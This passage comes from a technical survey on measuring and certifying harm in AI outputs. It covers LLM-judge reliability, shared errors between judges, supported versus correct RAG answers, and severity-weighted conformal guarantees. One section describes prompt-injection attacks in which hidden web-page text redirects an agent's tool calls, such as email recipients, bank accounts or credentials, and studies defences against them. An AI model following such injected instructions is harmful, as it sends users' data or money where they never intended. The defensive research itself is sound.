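| Harmful, labelled harmless | 48 | 9 |
| Harmless, labelled harmful | 9 | 48 |
| Harmless, labelled harmless | 872 | 872 |
| Agreement | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Kappa | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Declared risk | 8.0% | 11.9% |
| True harm rate | 11.9% | 8.0% |

With a 10% target, the evaluator on the left can certify a system that is too harmful, while the one on the right blocks a system that is safe enough.

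Kappa also changes with the share of harmful outputs, even if the evaluator doesn't change. With a miss rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, kappa is 0.59 when half of the outputs are harmful and 0.46 when 1% are. A kappa measured on a balanced test set therefore doesn't carry over to accepted outputs, where harm is rare.

Plain agreement is more useful here, provided it is measured on accepted outputs. Declared risk and harm can't differ by more than the share of wrong labels, which is 5.7 points in both columns. An operator who publishes the full two-by-two table shows both the size and the direction of the difference. Agreement among the human raters shows only how consistently they read the rule, and the rule may still be wrong. The three receipt annotators read it in much the same way, reaching 0.83 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

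### Consistency tests

Some faults in a judge can be found without human labels. For instance, a tester can give a judge the same answer twice and see whether it declares a winner. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers. They tested four models, each with a neutral and a strict prompt. Seven of the eight combinations never declared a winner in 102 attempts, and the eighth, gpt-oss-120b with the neutral prompt, declared one twice. Another model never declared a winner on 485 further questions.

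The results for Llama-3.1-8B, an older and smaller model, show how such a test can mislead. The model returned a tie for all 40 pairs of identical texts but picked a winner in all 80 trials with blank answers. Pooling these trials gives a false-preference rate of 67%, but every false preference came from blank answers, which a real system would probably reject before judging.

Passing is also weak evidence of good judgement, since a judge that always declares a tie would pass. In a separate test, Usami and colleagues wrote 60 pairs of answers that differed in wording but met the same number of requirements. Llama-3.1-8B picked a winner every time, and in 58 pairs it chose the same position in both orders. On the 485 questions, the judge with the strict prompt chose the benchmark's preferred answer in 80% of trials overall, but in only 38% of those that tested precise instruction following.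 A tie counted as a failure, and nobody rechecked the benchmark's preferences, which are themselves labels. The overall figure would be badly misleading for an operator who used that judge to label the outputs of a system whose main task is following detailed instructions.

Another test checks for circular preferences, where a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking fits all three judgments, so at least one must be wrong if the texts have a true order. Gupta and Kumar, in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, tested four judges on SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. On average, only 0.8% to 4.1% of comparisons violated a consistent order, yet 33% to 67% of documents had at least one circular preference. Both can be true because each document has many trios of summaries. With 50 independent trios per document and a 1% rate, 39% of documents would have at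 least one circular preference.

Gupta and Kumar also used split conformal prediction to return a set of plausible human scores on a scale from 1 to 5. The sets averaged about 3.0 scores for relevance, 3.9 for coherence, and 4.9 for fluency and consistency. A set containing 4.9 of the five possible scores on average is valid but gives almost no information. The criterion being rated mattered more than the choice of judge, so a judge's record on one kind of loss is weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

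### Errors that judges share

A consistent judge can still make the same mistakes as the system it grades. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. This happened more often between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

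They then used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, treating its answers as correct. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. An operator seeking a certificate would naturally pick a judge stronger than the system, which makes the declared risk too low. A very strong judge reduces the problem because it has few mistakes to share.

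More recent models seem to share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges on pairs of answers from RewardBench. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges have the same error rate $e$ and an error correlation of ρ, then

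$$\mathbb P(\text{second wrong}\mid\text{first wrong})=e+\rho\,(1-e).$$

The second judge is wrong on 8% of all cases, but on about 60% of the cases the first judge gets wrong. Adding a judge from another company therefore catches far fewer mistakes than one would expect from its overall accuracy.

Wrong reference labels could explain part of this correlation, because every good judge appears to err whenever the label is wrong. If 4% of the labels were wrong, and two judges made independent errors on another 4% of pairs, their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels hardly changes their estimate, but they tested this on ten judgements from five small open models, whose errors far outnumber the flips. They acknowledge that their experiment doesn't show why the strongest judges err together.

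Those ten judgements had an average error correlation of 0.21. By the standard formula $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, they carry about as much information as 3.5 independent judgements. An operator who asked ten judges about each of 1,000 outputs and entered all 10,000 labels into the binomial bound would make it much too tight. Adding small models to a panel of frontier ones made the errors more independent, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time on RewardBench, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone.

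Language models can share errors with other kinds of automated judges, and strict judges can share errors as well as lenient ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which score text against a rubric faster and more cheaply. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. The judges tended to grade lower than the human raters did, so shared errors can also produce false alarms.

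Confident errors matter most, since a system accepts the outputs it is confident about. If the confidence score and the judge come from similar models, a wrong answer that looks right to one will often look right to the other. Acceptance then raises the judge's miss rate, as it did for subtle harm in the earlier example. Let $m$ be the judge's miss rate over all harmful outputs, $a$ the share of harmful outputs that the system accepts, and ρ the correlation, among harmful outputs, between being accepted and being missed. The miss rate among accepted outputs is then

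$$m_A=m+\rho\sqrt{m(1-m)\,\frac{1-a}{a}} .$$

If a judge misses 20% of harmful outputs, and its misses correlate with the system's acceptances at 0.21, as in the small open models, then its miss rate is higher among the harmful outputs the system accepts. The rate is 28% when the system accepts half of all harmful outputs, and 45% when a stricter threshold lowers that to a tenth. The stricter threshold reduces harm, but the judge detects a smaller share of the harmful outputs that remain.

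The calculation is an extrapolation because the measured correlations describe errors across whole benchmarks, not acceptance and misses among harmful outputs. The receipt audit found no missed errors, but its system scored each field partly by whether the value appeared in the document, and its labels came from reference values instead of a second model. A system whose confidence score and labels both come from language models has neither safeguard.

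## Benchmarks that separate correct answers from supported answers

Even a judge that makes no mistakes can only apply the rule its operator wrote. Many systems now use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they answer each question from documents that a search step fetches. For these systems, the rule can test for correctness, faithfulness or both, and an answer can have either property without the other. An answer is correct if it agrees with the facts or with a reference answer, and faithful if the retrieved documents support it.

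### Four kinds of answer

Suppose an assistant answers staff questions from a company's documents.

| Answer | Example | Who it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and supported | "How much notice must I give?" The current handbook says 30 days, and so does the assistant. | Nobody |
| Correct but unsupported | "What is the sales tax on books?" The search finds only a page about invoices, and the assistant gives the right rate from memory. | An accountant who must cite a source, but not someone who just wants the rate |
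| Incorrect but supported | "How long is parental leave?" The search finds an old policy that gives 12 weeks, and the assistant repeats it. The current policy gives 16. | An employee who plans around the answer, but not an auditor who wants to know what the old policy said |
| Incorrect and unsupported | "Does the company insure my bicycle?" No document mentions bicycles, the assistant says yes, and the truth is no. | Anyone who relies on it |

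An operator who certifies one property can still say something about the other, by the same accounting that linked harm to labels. If a certificate limits unsupported answers to α, then among accepted answers

$$P(\text{incorrect})\le\alpha+P(\text{supported but incorrect}).$$

If it limits incorrect answers to α instead, then

$$P(\text{unsupported})\le\alpha+P(\text{correct but unsupported}).$$

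If at most 10% of accepted answers are unsupported, and another 5% are supported but wrong, up to 15% of accepted answers can be wrong. To estimate that 5%, someone has to label a sample of accepted answers for both support and correctness.

### How often the two properties part

Few datasets label answers for both truth and support. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) built one from 76 questions that need long answers. Four small open models answered each question, given three Wikipedia passages. GPT-4o split the answers into single claims, and a version of GPT-4o with web search labelled each claim for truth and for support. People then rechecked every claim it had marked as false or unverifiable.

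| Model | True | False | Unsupported | True but unsupported, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 91.0% | 5.8% | 62.6% | 54% |
| Falcon 3B | 91.4% | 6.0% | 61.5% | 53% |
| Llama 8B | 89.4% | 5.0% | 64.6% | 54% |
| Gemma 4B | 88.8% | 5.7% | 54.5% | 43% |

Fadeeva and colleagues publish the totals for each label but not how many claims had both, so the last column gives the smallest overlap the totals allow. For Llama 3B, 91.0% and 62.6% add up to 153.6%, so at least 53.6% of claims must be both true and unsupported. The totals also mean that no more than 6% of claims can be supported but false.

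Taken at face value, the results would therefore let an operator infer a good deal about false claims from a limit on unsupported ones, because the correction is at most 6 points, but almost nothing about support from a limit on false claims.

Two features of the dataset weaken this reading. First, the prompt told the models to draw half of their claims from the passages and half from their own knowledge, so the high share of unsupported claims partly reflects that instruction. Second, people corrected claims wrongly marked false but did not recheck those marked true, and a sample suggested that about one in ten of the "true" labels was wrong. For Llama 3B, that would be roughly 8% of all claims, more than the 5.8% labelled false. The 6% cap therefore applies only to supported claims labelled false, and the real share of supported but false claims could be higher.

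The labels for support are even less reliable than the labels for truth. Two annotators who checked the same 100 claims agreed on truth for 87% and on support for 78%. Whether a passage supports a claim is often a matter of degree. In one example, most chestnuts ripen within a 10–30 day period according to the passage, and the model's claim is that this is the best time to harvest them.

#### Scores for support and scores for truth

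The same data show that a score can measure support well and still reveal little about truth. AlignScore, a small model that rates how well a text supports a claim, ranked a supported Llama 3B claim above an unsupported one 86% of the time. When used to detect false claims, it had an average precision of 0.075, compared with about 0.06 for random guessing.

FRANQ, the method that Fadeeva and colleagues propose, keeps the two questions apart and joins them with

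$$P(\text{true})=P(\text{supported})\,P(\text{true}\mid\text{supported})+P(\text{unsupported})\,P(\text{true}\mid\text{unsupported}).$$

AlignScore estimates the probability of support. For long answers, the other two estimates are the model's own probability for the claim with the passages in the prompt and its probability without them. The latter approximates an estimate based only on the model's training. Calibration on labelled examples then puts these two estimates on a common scale. This nearly doubled the average precision for Llama 3B, to 0.14, which is still low, so an operator who used the score to certify truth would probably have to withhold many true claims.

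In another test, Fadeeva and colleagues used short-answer questions and had GPT-4o rewrite half of the retrieved passages to contain plausible errors, such as a wrong date. They measured how well each score ranks answers by correctness, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. AlignScore fell from 0.21 to −0.03. A version of FRANQ that checks even supported answers against the model's memory scored 0.48. The 6% cap on supported but false claims came from ordinary Wikipedia passages, so it may not hold for an operator whose documents are out of date.

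#### The same answer with different evidence

*SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) separates correctness from support by varying the evidence while keeping the question and answer fixed. Its questions come from HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from more than one passage. The answer counts as supported when all the necessary passages are present. The evidence counts as insufficient when one of them is missing, or when the passages are irrelevant or are on topic but lack the key fact. A fifth condition keeps the evidence and changes the answer so that the passages refute it.

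The answer is correct in four of these conditions but supported in only one. If all five were equally common, the same answers would have an average loss of 20% under a rule that counts incorrect answers and 80% under a rule that counts unsupported ones.

Their verifier compares the answer with each passage and combines the results. When it answered only the 30% of cases it was most confident about, 16% of its answers lacked support, against 26% for a simpler method that averages the passages' scores. When it answered 70% of cases, 55% of its answers lacked support. That rate is high mostly because only about a third of the benchmark's cases appear to have supported answers. The verifier had apparently found nearly all of these by the time it answered 50% of cases, since going from 50% to 70% added none. None of these rates is certified, and Qiu and colleagues found that thresholds tuned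 to a fixed risk were too strict to be useful.

Qiu and colleagues also compared their verifier with GPT-4o. On their own benchmark, the verifier scored 0.90 and GPT-4o scored 0.73 on a measure that averages over the three labels. On HaluBench, a collection of answers with and without hallucinations, GPT-4o was better at finding the hallucinated ones, scoring 0.74 against the verifier's 0.33. They conclude that checking evidence and detecting hallucinations are distinct problems. That may well be so, but they acknowledge that the change of domain could also explain the reversal, since the verifier was trained on their benchmark and not on HaluBench.

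#### Citations as evidence of support

One easy annotation rule is to count an answer as supported if it cites a document that contains the right words. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to avoid this rule, because a model may produce an answer from what it learned in training and then find a matching document to cite. The paper's terms differ from those used so far. "Citation correctness" means that the cited document supports the statement, and a citation is "faithful" only if the model also relied on the document to produce the statement.

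One experiment tested Command-R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer with citations, on real search questions. The researchers took short phrases that the model had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", appended them to other documents without factual context, and asked the question again. When the model repeated the original statement, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if that document was random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

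These rates cover only planted documents, so the abstract overstates the result by describing up to 57% of citations as unfaithful. They also don't measure how often answers are correct but unsupported. In the last group, there was also another reason to cite the document. But the experiment does show that a bare phrase can lead at least this one model to cite a document. An evaluator that only checks for a matching phrase would record no loss in such a case, even though the document doesn't support the answer.

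### What existing certificates declare

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced the certificate that most later work on long answers builds on. It guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, a reference entails every claim in the final answer. The method works as follows:

1. A language model splits each answer into claims, and a score rates each claim. One such score is the number of times the claim recurs when the model answers again.
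2. For each calibration question, the operator finds the lowest cutoff at and above which every surviving claim is entailed.
3. Split conformal prediction picks the cutoff for new answers from these values. With 50 questions and a 20% target, it is the 41st smallest.
4. The system deletes the claims below the cutoff and merges the rest into a new answer.

Whether Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem certifies correctness or faithfulness depends on the reference. They allow the reference to be as broad as everything one can find through Google, which brings the guarantee close to correctness. If the reference is the set of retrieved passages, the theorem certifies faithfulness. They say the guarantee holds for any definition of entailment, whether domain experts, crowd workers or an automated checker apply it.

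In their own experiments, they labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 inputs from each of three datasets themselves, using Google to check the facts, because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd workers. They sorted claims into factual, subjective, unverifiable and false, and counted the first two as entailed, so calling an undistinguished politician "inspiring" in a biography adds no loss. Fewer than a third of the original biographies were free of unverifiable or false claims. The method raised that share to about 80% and kept around half of the claims.

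*C-RAG*, a 2024 method by Kang, Gürel and colleagues, brought conformal risk certificates to retrieval-augmented generation, according to Akter and colleagues.

#### Empty answers

Conformal factuality also needs the convention that an answer with no claims counts as correct. Without it, deleting claims might never make an answer safe. Atabuzzaman and colleagues used the same convention for their descriptions of photographs.

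The convention is harmless if few answers end up empty. Otherwise it hides the error rate among the answers people read. All the failures occur in answers with at least one claim left, so if a share $q$ of answers is non-empty,

$$P(\text{bad claim}\mid\text{non-empty})=\frac{P(\text{bad claim})}{q}\le\frac{\alpha}{q}.$$

This certificate bounds the average risk over all inputs, including those with empty answers, which are in effect withheld. It does not bound the selective risk, which is the risk among non-empty answers. With a 10% target and 40% of answers non-empty, a quarter of the answers that reach users can contain a bad claim.

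An empty answer also fails the user. It can be the right outcome when the documents lack the answer, but a loss that gives every empty answer zero is the same whether the documents lacked the answer or the system deleted a correct one.

#### A test of conformal factuality with retrieval

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, studied these problems in March 2026. They gave the system reference material sufficient to answer each question, so that poor retrieval couldn't explain its failures. The tasks were biographies of 601 people with Wikipedia pages, about 1,000 competition maths problems, and 1,000 real search questions. They compared 13 open models as scorers, along with small models that judge only whether one text entails another. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, split the answers into claims and labelled each claim as factual or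 not. (They checked a sample of its labels against human ones.)

To the usual measure, the share of answers with no false claims left, they added four more:

- the non-empty rate;
- the share without false claims among non-empty answers only;
- sufficient correctness, the share of answers with enough correct information to answer the question;
- the same share among answers that had enough information before filtering, which shows what the filter itself destroyed.

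The third measure matters because an answer can be true, supported and non-empty but still leave out what the user asked for. At strict targets, every scorer removed many true claims along with the false ones. Larger scorers weren't reliably better, and on biographies the small entailment model matched or beat the language models.

Chen and colleagues then tested what happens when calibration and test data differ. In one experiment they calibrated on the 50 inputs that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled for each task and tested on answers from a different model. Factuality fell below the target, mostly at strict levels and most of all in maths. When they calibrated on 50 questions answered by the same model, the shortfall largely disappeared.

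Chen and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the change of model, but the evaluator seems to have changed as well. People labelled the old calibration claims using Google, while GPT-5-nano labelled the test claims. If one judged more strictly than the other, the measured factuality would shift even if the answers were equally good. The experiment can't separate the two causes, but relabelling the old claims with GPT-5-nano would have been a simple way to do so.

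In the second experiment, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in test answers with plausible false ones, and factuality dropped sharply at every step. The test was demanding because they kept only the false claims that a language model classified as possibly its own output. Adding false claims to the calibration set as well brought factuality back to the target if their share was at least as high as in the test set. With 10% in the calibration set and 25% in the test set, factuality stayed far below the target. Adding them also left many more answers empty, and empty answers are usually counted as successes.

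### A certificate for unsupported content

Akter and colleagues are unusually explicit about which property they certify with Fed-SRC, their August 2026 certificate. Fed-SRC lets several organisations calibrate one threshold together without sharing prompts, answers or labels. Each organisation sends only counts of scores and losses, with random noise added for privacy. A threshold passes if the certified bound on selective risk is at most the target and the system accepts at least 5% of answers.

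The declared loss is 1 if a response has any unsupported content and 0 otherwise. It is separate from whether the response is true or agrees with a reference answer. If a response has ten claims and each independently has a 2% chance of being unsupported, the average loss is 18%. If the loss were instead the share of claims that are unsupported, the average would be 2%. A 10% target would therefore be easy to meet with the share-based loss but out of reach with the declared one.

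They fixed two targets before the experiments, 10% and 20%, and used two sources of labelled responses. RAGTruth contains answers, summaries and descriptions that language models wrote from given texts, with the unsupported passages marked. HaluEval pairs each good answer with a deliberately bad one, which ChatGPT wrote and a filter selected.

| Target | RAGTruth | HaluEval questions |
|---|---|---|
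| 10% | Never certified | Never certified |
| 20%, no privacy noise | Never certified | 200 of 200 trials |
| 20%, weak privacy | Never certified | 183 of 200 trials |
| 20%, moderate privacy | Never certified | 11 of 200 trials |
| 20%, strong privacy | Never certified | 0 of 200 trials |

At a 30% target, which they tried afterwards, the method also certified answers to RAGTruth questions.

Artificial labels may make certificates easier to get, since a deliberately written bad answer may be easier to spot than a model's real mistake. Comparing HaluEval with RAGTruth can't establish this, because the datasets differ in too many other ways. Half of the HaluEval answers are bad by design, and the model that scored them hadn't written them, whereas on RAGTruth the same model wrote and scored the responses. The tasks and response lengths also differ.

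HaluEval is also a poor benchmark for telling whether a certificate bounds failures of correctness or failures of support. Its good answers are presumably both correct and supported, and its bad ones neither, so the mixed cases in the table of four (correct but unsupported, supported but incorrect) rarely occur, and a certificate for support would look like one for correctness.

Even the successful result, 200 out of 200, applies more narrowly than it appears to. The calibration set had 480 distinct answers, and each trial without privacy noise drew from them about 19,000 times, or about 40 times per answer. The certificate is therefore better evidence about those 480 labelled answers than about new ones. The system accepted about 45 of 320 other answers, and on average 4.7 of those accepted were bad. That is a risk of 10.5%, with a 95% interval of 3.7% to 24.1%, which includes values above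 the target. Akter and colleagues report this and withdraw an earlier caption that claimed otherwise.

#### Reliance on the evidence as a score

The score behind the HaluEval result measures a third thing, neither correctness nor support. Information lift compares the model's probability for its own answer with and without the retrieved text:

$$\text{lift}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p(y_t\mid\text{question, evidence, earlier words})}{p(y_t\mid\text{question, earlier words})},$$

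where $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the words of the answer. (Akter and colleagues also set negative terms to zero, cap large ones and rescale the result.) A high value means that the evidence made the answer more likely. It is closer to what Wallat and colleagues call faithfulness, and a model can rely heavily on a passage and misread it.

A poor score reduces the number of accepted outputs and can leave nothing to certify, but it doesn't make a certificate invalid. Information lift produced a certificate in one of six combinations of dataset and task. A detector that uses the model's internal workings produced one in a different combination, and FRANQ produced one on HaluEval summaries, where both of the others failed. An operator can't tell in advance which score will work for the declared loss.

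#### The untested annotation rule

Akter and colleagues list human disagreement, weak automated judges and the mismatch between correctness and faithfulness as reasons their loss may be "an imperfect proxy for the intended harm". But they did not change the annotation rule within either dataset. They describe sensitivity to label noise as bounded by construction rather than measured. The certificate takes every label as given, however, so a bound on label errors would have to come from outside it.

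Existing theory is enough to measure how much the certificate depends on the labeling rule. Researchers could have a second group of annotators relabel the same RAGTruth responses, or have the same annotators label them for truth as well as support, and then rerun the procedure on each set of labels. Changes in the chosen threshold and in the share of accepted answers would show the size of the effect. Without such a comparison, it is unclear whether the failure at 20% on RAGTruth reflects the responses, the scores or a strict reading of "unsupported".

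Akter and colleagues also warn that a certificate gives false reassurance if an operator presents "supported by retrieved evidence" as "true in the world". They recommend showing users the declared loss, the target population, the risk level and the date of the last calibration. For the employee who asked about parental leave, the date of the policy would be more useful than any of these, because the assistant's answer understates the leave by four weeks even though its loss is 0.

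## Applied studies that write the loss in terms of harm

An error count gives a misspelt street name the same weight as a missed cancer, so a limit on errors can fail to control the harm it was meant to control, even if every label is accurate. To address this, researchers have tried writing the loss in terms of harm for AI agents, medical images and decision support. This helps, but it needs many more labelled cases, and someone has to judge what counts as severe.

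### How an average hides severe errors

Suppose a system accepts 1,000 outputs, 100 of them about severe cases. An operator who considers an error on a severe case ten times as bad as any other error could assign it a loss of 1 and other errors a loss of 0.1.

| | Outputs | Errors | Error rate | Loss per error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 100 | 30 | 30% | 1 | 30 |
| Other cases | 900 | 20 | 2.2% | 0.1 | 2 |
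| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | | 32 |

The average error rate is 5%, so the system meets a 5% target while getting 30% of the severe cases wrong. On its own, weighting errors by severity makes this worse. Because the loss can't exceed 1, weighting lowers the loss for minor errors instead of raising it for severe ones, and the average loss falls to 3.2%. The system could then get 48 of the 100 severe cases wrong and still meet the 5% target.

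The operator therefore has to lower the target as well. If a share $p$ of the outputs is severe, and a severe error has a loss of 1, an average loss of at most α guarantees only that

$$P(\text{error}\mid\text{severe})\le\frac{\alpha}{p}.$$

Keeping the severe error rate at 5% here requires a target of 0.5%. With a plain error count, that target allows five errors of any kind per 1,000 outputs. With the weighted loss, it allows three severe errors and 20 minor ones. This is an improvement, but a system with 51 minor errors and no severe ones would fail. A separate limit for severe cases, like the one for disputed surgical videos, avoids this.

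### Recipients and passwords in tool calls

AI agents act by calling tools, such as an email program, and each call has several fields. Text from a web page may properly influence the body of an email, but hidden instructions on the page shouldn't change the recipient. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) sort fields by role and give each role its own threshold and target. The loss is 1 if untrusted text has changed a field against the user's intent and the system lets the field through.

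Fields that set a destination, such as a recipient or bank account, made up about 12% of all fields in their data. A 1% limit on the average over all fields therefore allows violations in about 8% of destination fields. Keeping violations in destination fields to 1% would require lowering the limit on the average to 0.12%.

Rahman and colleagues prove that a controller given only average losses can't avoid being stricter than necessary for some populations. They construct two populations with identical scores and average losses. In one, all the violations are in message text, and in the other they are all in destination fields. The controller can't distinguish the two populations, so it has to be strict enough for the dangerous one in both cases.

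The study tested the method on recorded runs of six language models under attack. In one test that limited the average violation rate to 10%, the average was 2.9%, yet every attacked destination field got through. The study also tried four losses with a single threshold for all roles, including losses that weighted fields by risk or by rarity. With each loss, the rate of destination violations exceeded a 1% limit for at least one model, and the worst cases ranged from 3.2% to 21.2%. With a separate threshold for each role, the rate was 0.3% or less for every model.

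The thresholds also kept destination violations within a 2% limit on unfamiliar tools, which the certificate doesn't cover. They did so in all 24 combinations of model and toolset, while a single threshold calibrated on the average did so in 12.

This protection is expensive. When the system rejected every suspicious call, agents completed about 10% of their tasks, compared with 27% under the average limit and 35% with no defence. Restoring suspicious fields to a trusted value raised the figure to 25%. (Because the runs were recorded, no agent had the chance to try another way.)

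Credentials, such as passwords, are among the most dangerous fields to get wrong and among the rarest. No calibration set had more than 22 of them, and certifying a 1% limit takes at least 99 even if none is violated. Rahman and colleagues therefore pool credentials with destinations and commands, which brings back the averaging they set out to avoid. For GPT-4o, the pool has about 500 fields, so a 1% limit would allow about five violations, which could all be credentials. That would be 23% of 22 credentials, or a larger share if there are fewer. They observed no credential violations and acknowledge that the certificate covers only the pool as a whole.

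Another weakness of their declared loss is that it averages over all fields with a given role, attacked or not. In the benchmark, 85% to 94% of destination fields were attacked. If attackers reached only 1% of an operator's destination fields, a system that let every attack through would still meet a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues offer a version that calibrates only on attacked fields. This fixes the problem if the operator knows which calibration fields were attacked, which is easy only when researchers planted the attacks.

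### Harmful actions for severe diagnoses

*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (Li and Yu, 2026) applies a separate limit to severe cases in medical imaging. Its system returns a set of possible diagnoses and an action, such as routine follow-up or urgent referral. The set must contain the reference diagnosis at least 95% of the time, and the share of severe cases that get a harmful action must stay below the limit.

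Clinicians chose the actions, the harmful errors and the cost of each action for each diagnosis. For melanoma, routine follow-up costs 10, a dermatology referral 4, a biopsy 1 and an urgent specialist appointment 0. Only routine follow-up counts as a harmful action. For an image $x$, the system picks the set of diagnoses $S$ that minimises

$$\rho(S)-\beta\,p(S\mid x)+\gamma\,p(\text{severe}\mid x)\,\mathbf 1\{\text{the action for } S \text{ is harmful}\}.$$

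Here $\rho(S)$ is a cautious estimate of the loss from the action that follows from $S$. The next term rewards sets that are likely to contain the diagnosis, and the last penalises harmful actions when the image appears to show a severe condition. Varying β and γ gives 126 to 2,394 candidate rules, depending on the dataset.

The method uses one third of the calibration data to build the candidates, one third to test coverage and one third to test harm. The tests use the binomial bound, corrected for the number of candidates and groups. If no candidate passes both tests, the method still returns a rule but marks the evidence for it as weaker than a certificate. It gives no result only when asked for a claim about a single diagnosis that the data can't support.

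Li and Yu tried limits of 1%, 2% and 5% on three datasets. The table compares the number of severe cases they had for testing with the minimum they would need if the system made no errors.

| Images | Severe cases available | Needed for 5% | Needed for 2% | Needed for 1% | Limits certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 366 | 242 | 614 | 1,233 | 5% |
| Skin lesions | 344 | 199 | 505 | 1,015 | 5% |
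| Retinas | 65 | 180 | 457 | 918 | None |

The method thus certified two of the nine combinations. Claims about single diagnoses did worse. Of the seven severe diagnoses, only melanoma passed, at 5%. For squamous-cell carcinoma, a rarer skin cancer, the system made no errors in 42 cases, but the corrected upper bound was 21.6%. A single uncorrected test would still have given 6.9%, so the main obstacle is the shortage of cases. This is the minimum-group-size problem again, which a better model can't solve.

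Over ten random splits of the X-ray data, the harm penalty reduced the rate of harmful actions among severe cases from 4.7% to 0.5%, but raised the average cost of the chosen actions from 0.39 to 1.18. For skin lesions, it reduced the rate from 1.8% to 0.7%.

However, a much simpler rule, always taking the safe action, did better on two of the datasets by the study's own measures of harm and cost. It offers no diagnoses, but it produced no harmful actions and had a lower average cost than Li and Yu's method, at 1.25 against 1.53 for skin lesions and 1.42 against 1.71 for retinas.

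The results also depend on the clinicians' choices. When Li and Yu halved the penalty for harmful actions in severe X-ray cases, no candidate met the requirements at a 1% limit, even on the raw counts, and the harmful-action rate rose to about 3%. When they added an option to refer the patient to a person and defined it as harmless, the average penalty fell from 1.08 to between 0.28 and 0.40. At the lowest referral penalty, the system referred everyone. This loss doesn't include the harm that a long wait for a referral can cause. Giving antibiotics to a patient with COVID-19 has a penalty of 7 out of 10 but doesn't count as harmful, so the certificate doesn't limit it.

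### Harm compared with working alone

A doctor who makes a severe error while using a decision support system might have made the same error alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, count only the errors that the system causes. They study systems that require a person to choose from a set of candidate answers. Counterfactual harm occurs when someone who would have answered correctly alone answers wrongly with the system.

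Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person and case, so measuring this harm takes an assumption. Counterfactual monotonicity holds if a person who picks the right answer from a large set would also have picked it from any smaller set that contains it. Working alone amounts to choosing from the full list. A person who is right alone therefore stays right as long as the set contains the truth, and the rate of harm is

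$$H=P(\text{right alone, and the truth is not in the set}).$$

An operator can estimate this from people working alone, before anyone uses the system. The loss never rises as the sets grow, so conformal risk control applies directly.

The assumption could easily fail. Someone who would have said "dog" might start to doubt it when the system offers only "dog" and "wolf". No experiment can check this, because it would need the same person to answer the same question twice under otherwise identical conditions. Straitouri and colleagues therefore also consider interventional monotonicity, which requires only that people do at least as well on average with the smaller set. Experiments can test that. It gives a range instead of an exact value:

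$$P(\text{right alone, truth excluded})\le H\le P(\text{right alone, truth excluded})+P(\text{wrong alone, truth included}).$$

As the sets grow, the first probability falls and the added one rises, so the operator divides the limit between them and looks for a threshold that keeps each probability within its share.

The upper bound can be too high to be useful. Straitouri and colleagues note that the gap between the two bounds is often large. On the hardest pictures in their experiments, people working alone were right 77.1% of the time, while one of the classifiers was right 84.6% of the time. Each set contains the classifier's top answer, so in at least 7.5% of cases the set includes the truth and the person alone would have been wrong. The upper bound counts all of these cases as possible harm, though they are the ones where the system is most likely to help. Under the weaker assumption,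 this classifier therefore cannot be shown to meet a 5% limit, whatever threshold the operator sets.

The main experiments rely on the stronger assumption. They used 32,431 answers from 145 people who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories without help, and 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who chose from sets of categories. Every system that narrowed the choices caused some harm, but the thresholds found by the method typically kept it within the limit. On the hardest pictures, a 1% limit ruled out the thresholds that gave people the highest accuracy. On easier pictures, there was almost no conflict between improving accuracy and limiting harm. But the experiments calculated harm with the same formula, so they couldn't detect cases where a set misled someone even though it contained the true category.

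The method also assumes that the reference labels are correct. Random label errors tend to make this certificate too lax, although they usually make certificates too strict. If the reference label is wrong, a person who answered correctly without the system appears to have been wrong, so the loss is zero even if the system caused harm. For example, if the true rate of harm is 5%, a tenth of the labels are replaced at random, and people's own answers fall outside the set a fifth of the time, the declared rate is about 4.6%. The effect is small for photographs of dogs and trucks, where labels are reliable. It could be larger in medicine, because the cases that specialists mislabel may also be the ones in which the system excludes the right diagnosis.

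### Who judges severity

In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) certified five general-purpose models' answers to questions about scans and pathology slides. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled each answer as correct or incorrect after seeing the image, the question and a reference answer. They acknowledge that the certificate is relative to these labels and doesn't show that a clinician would agree with them.

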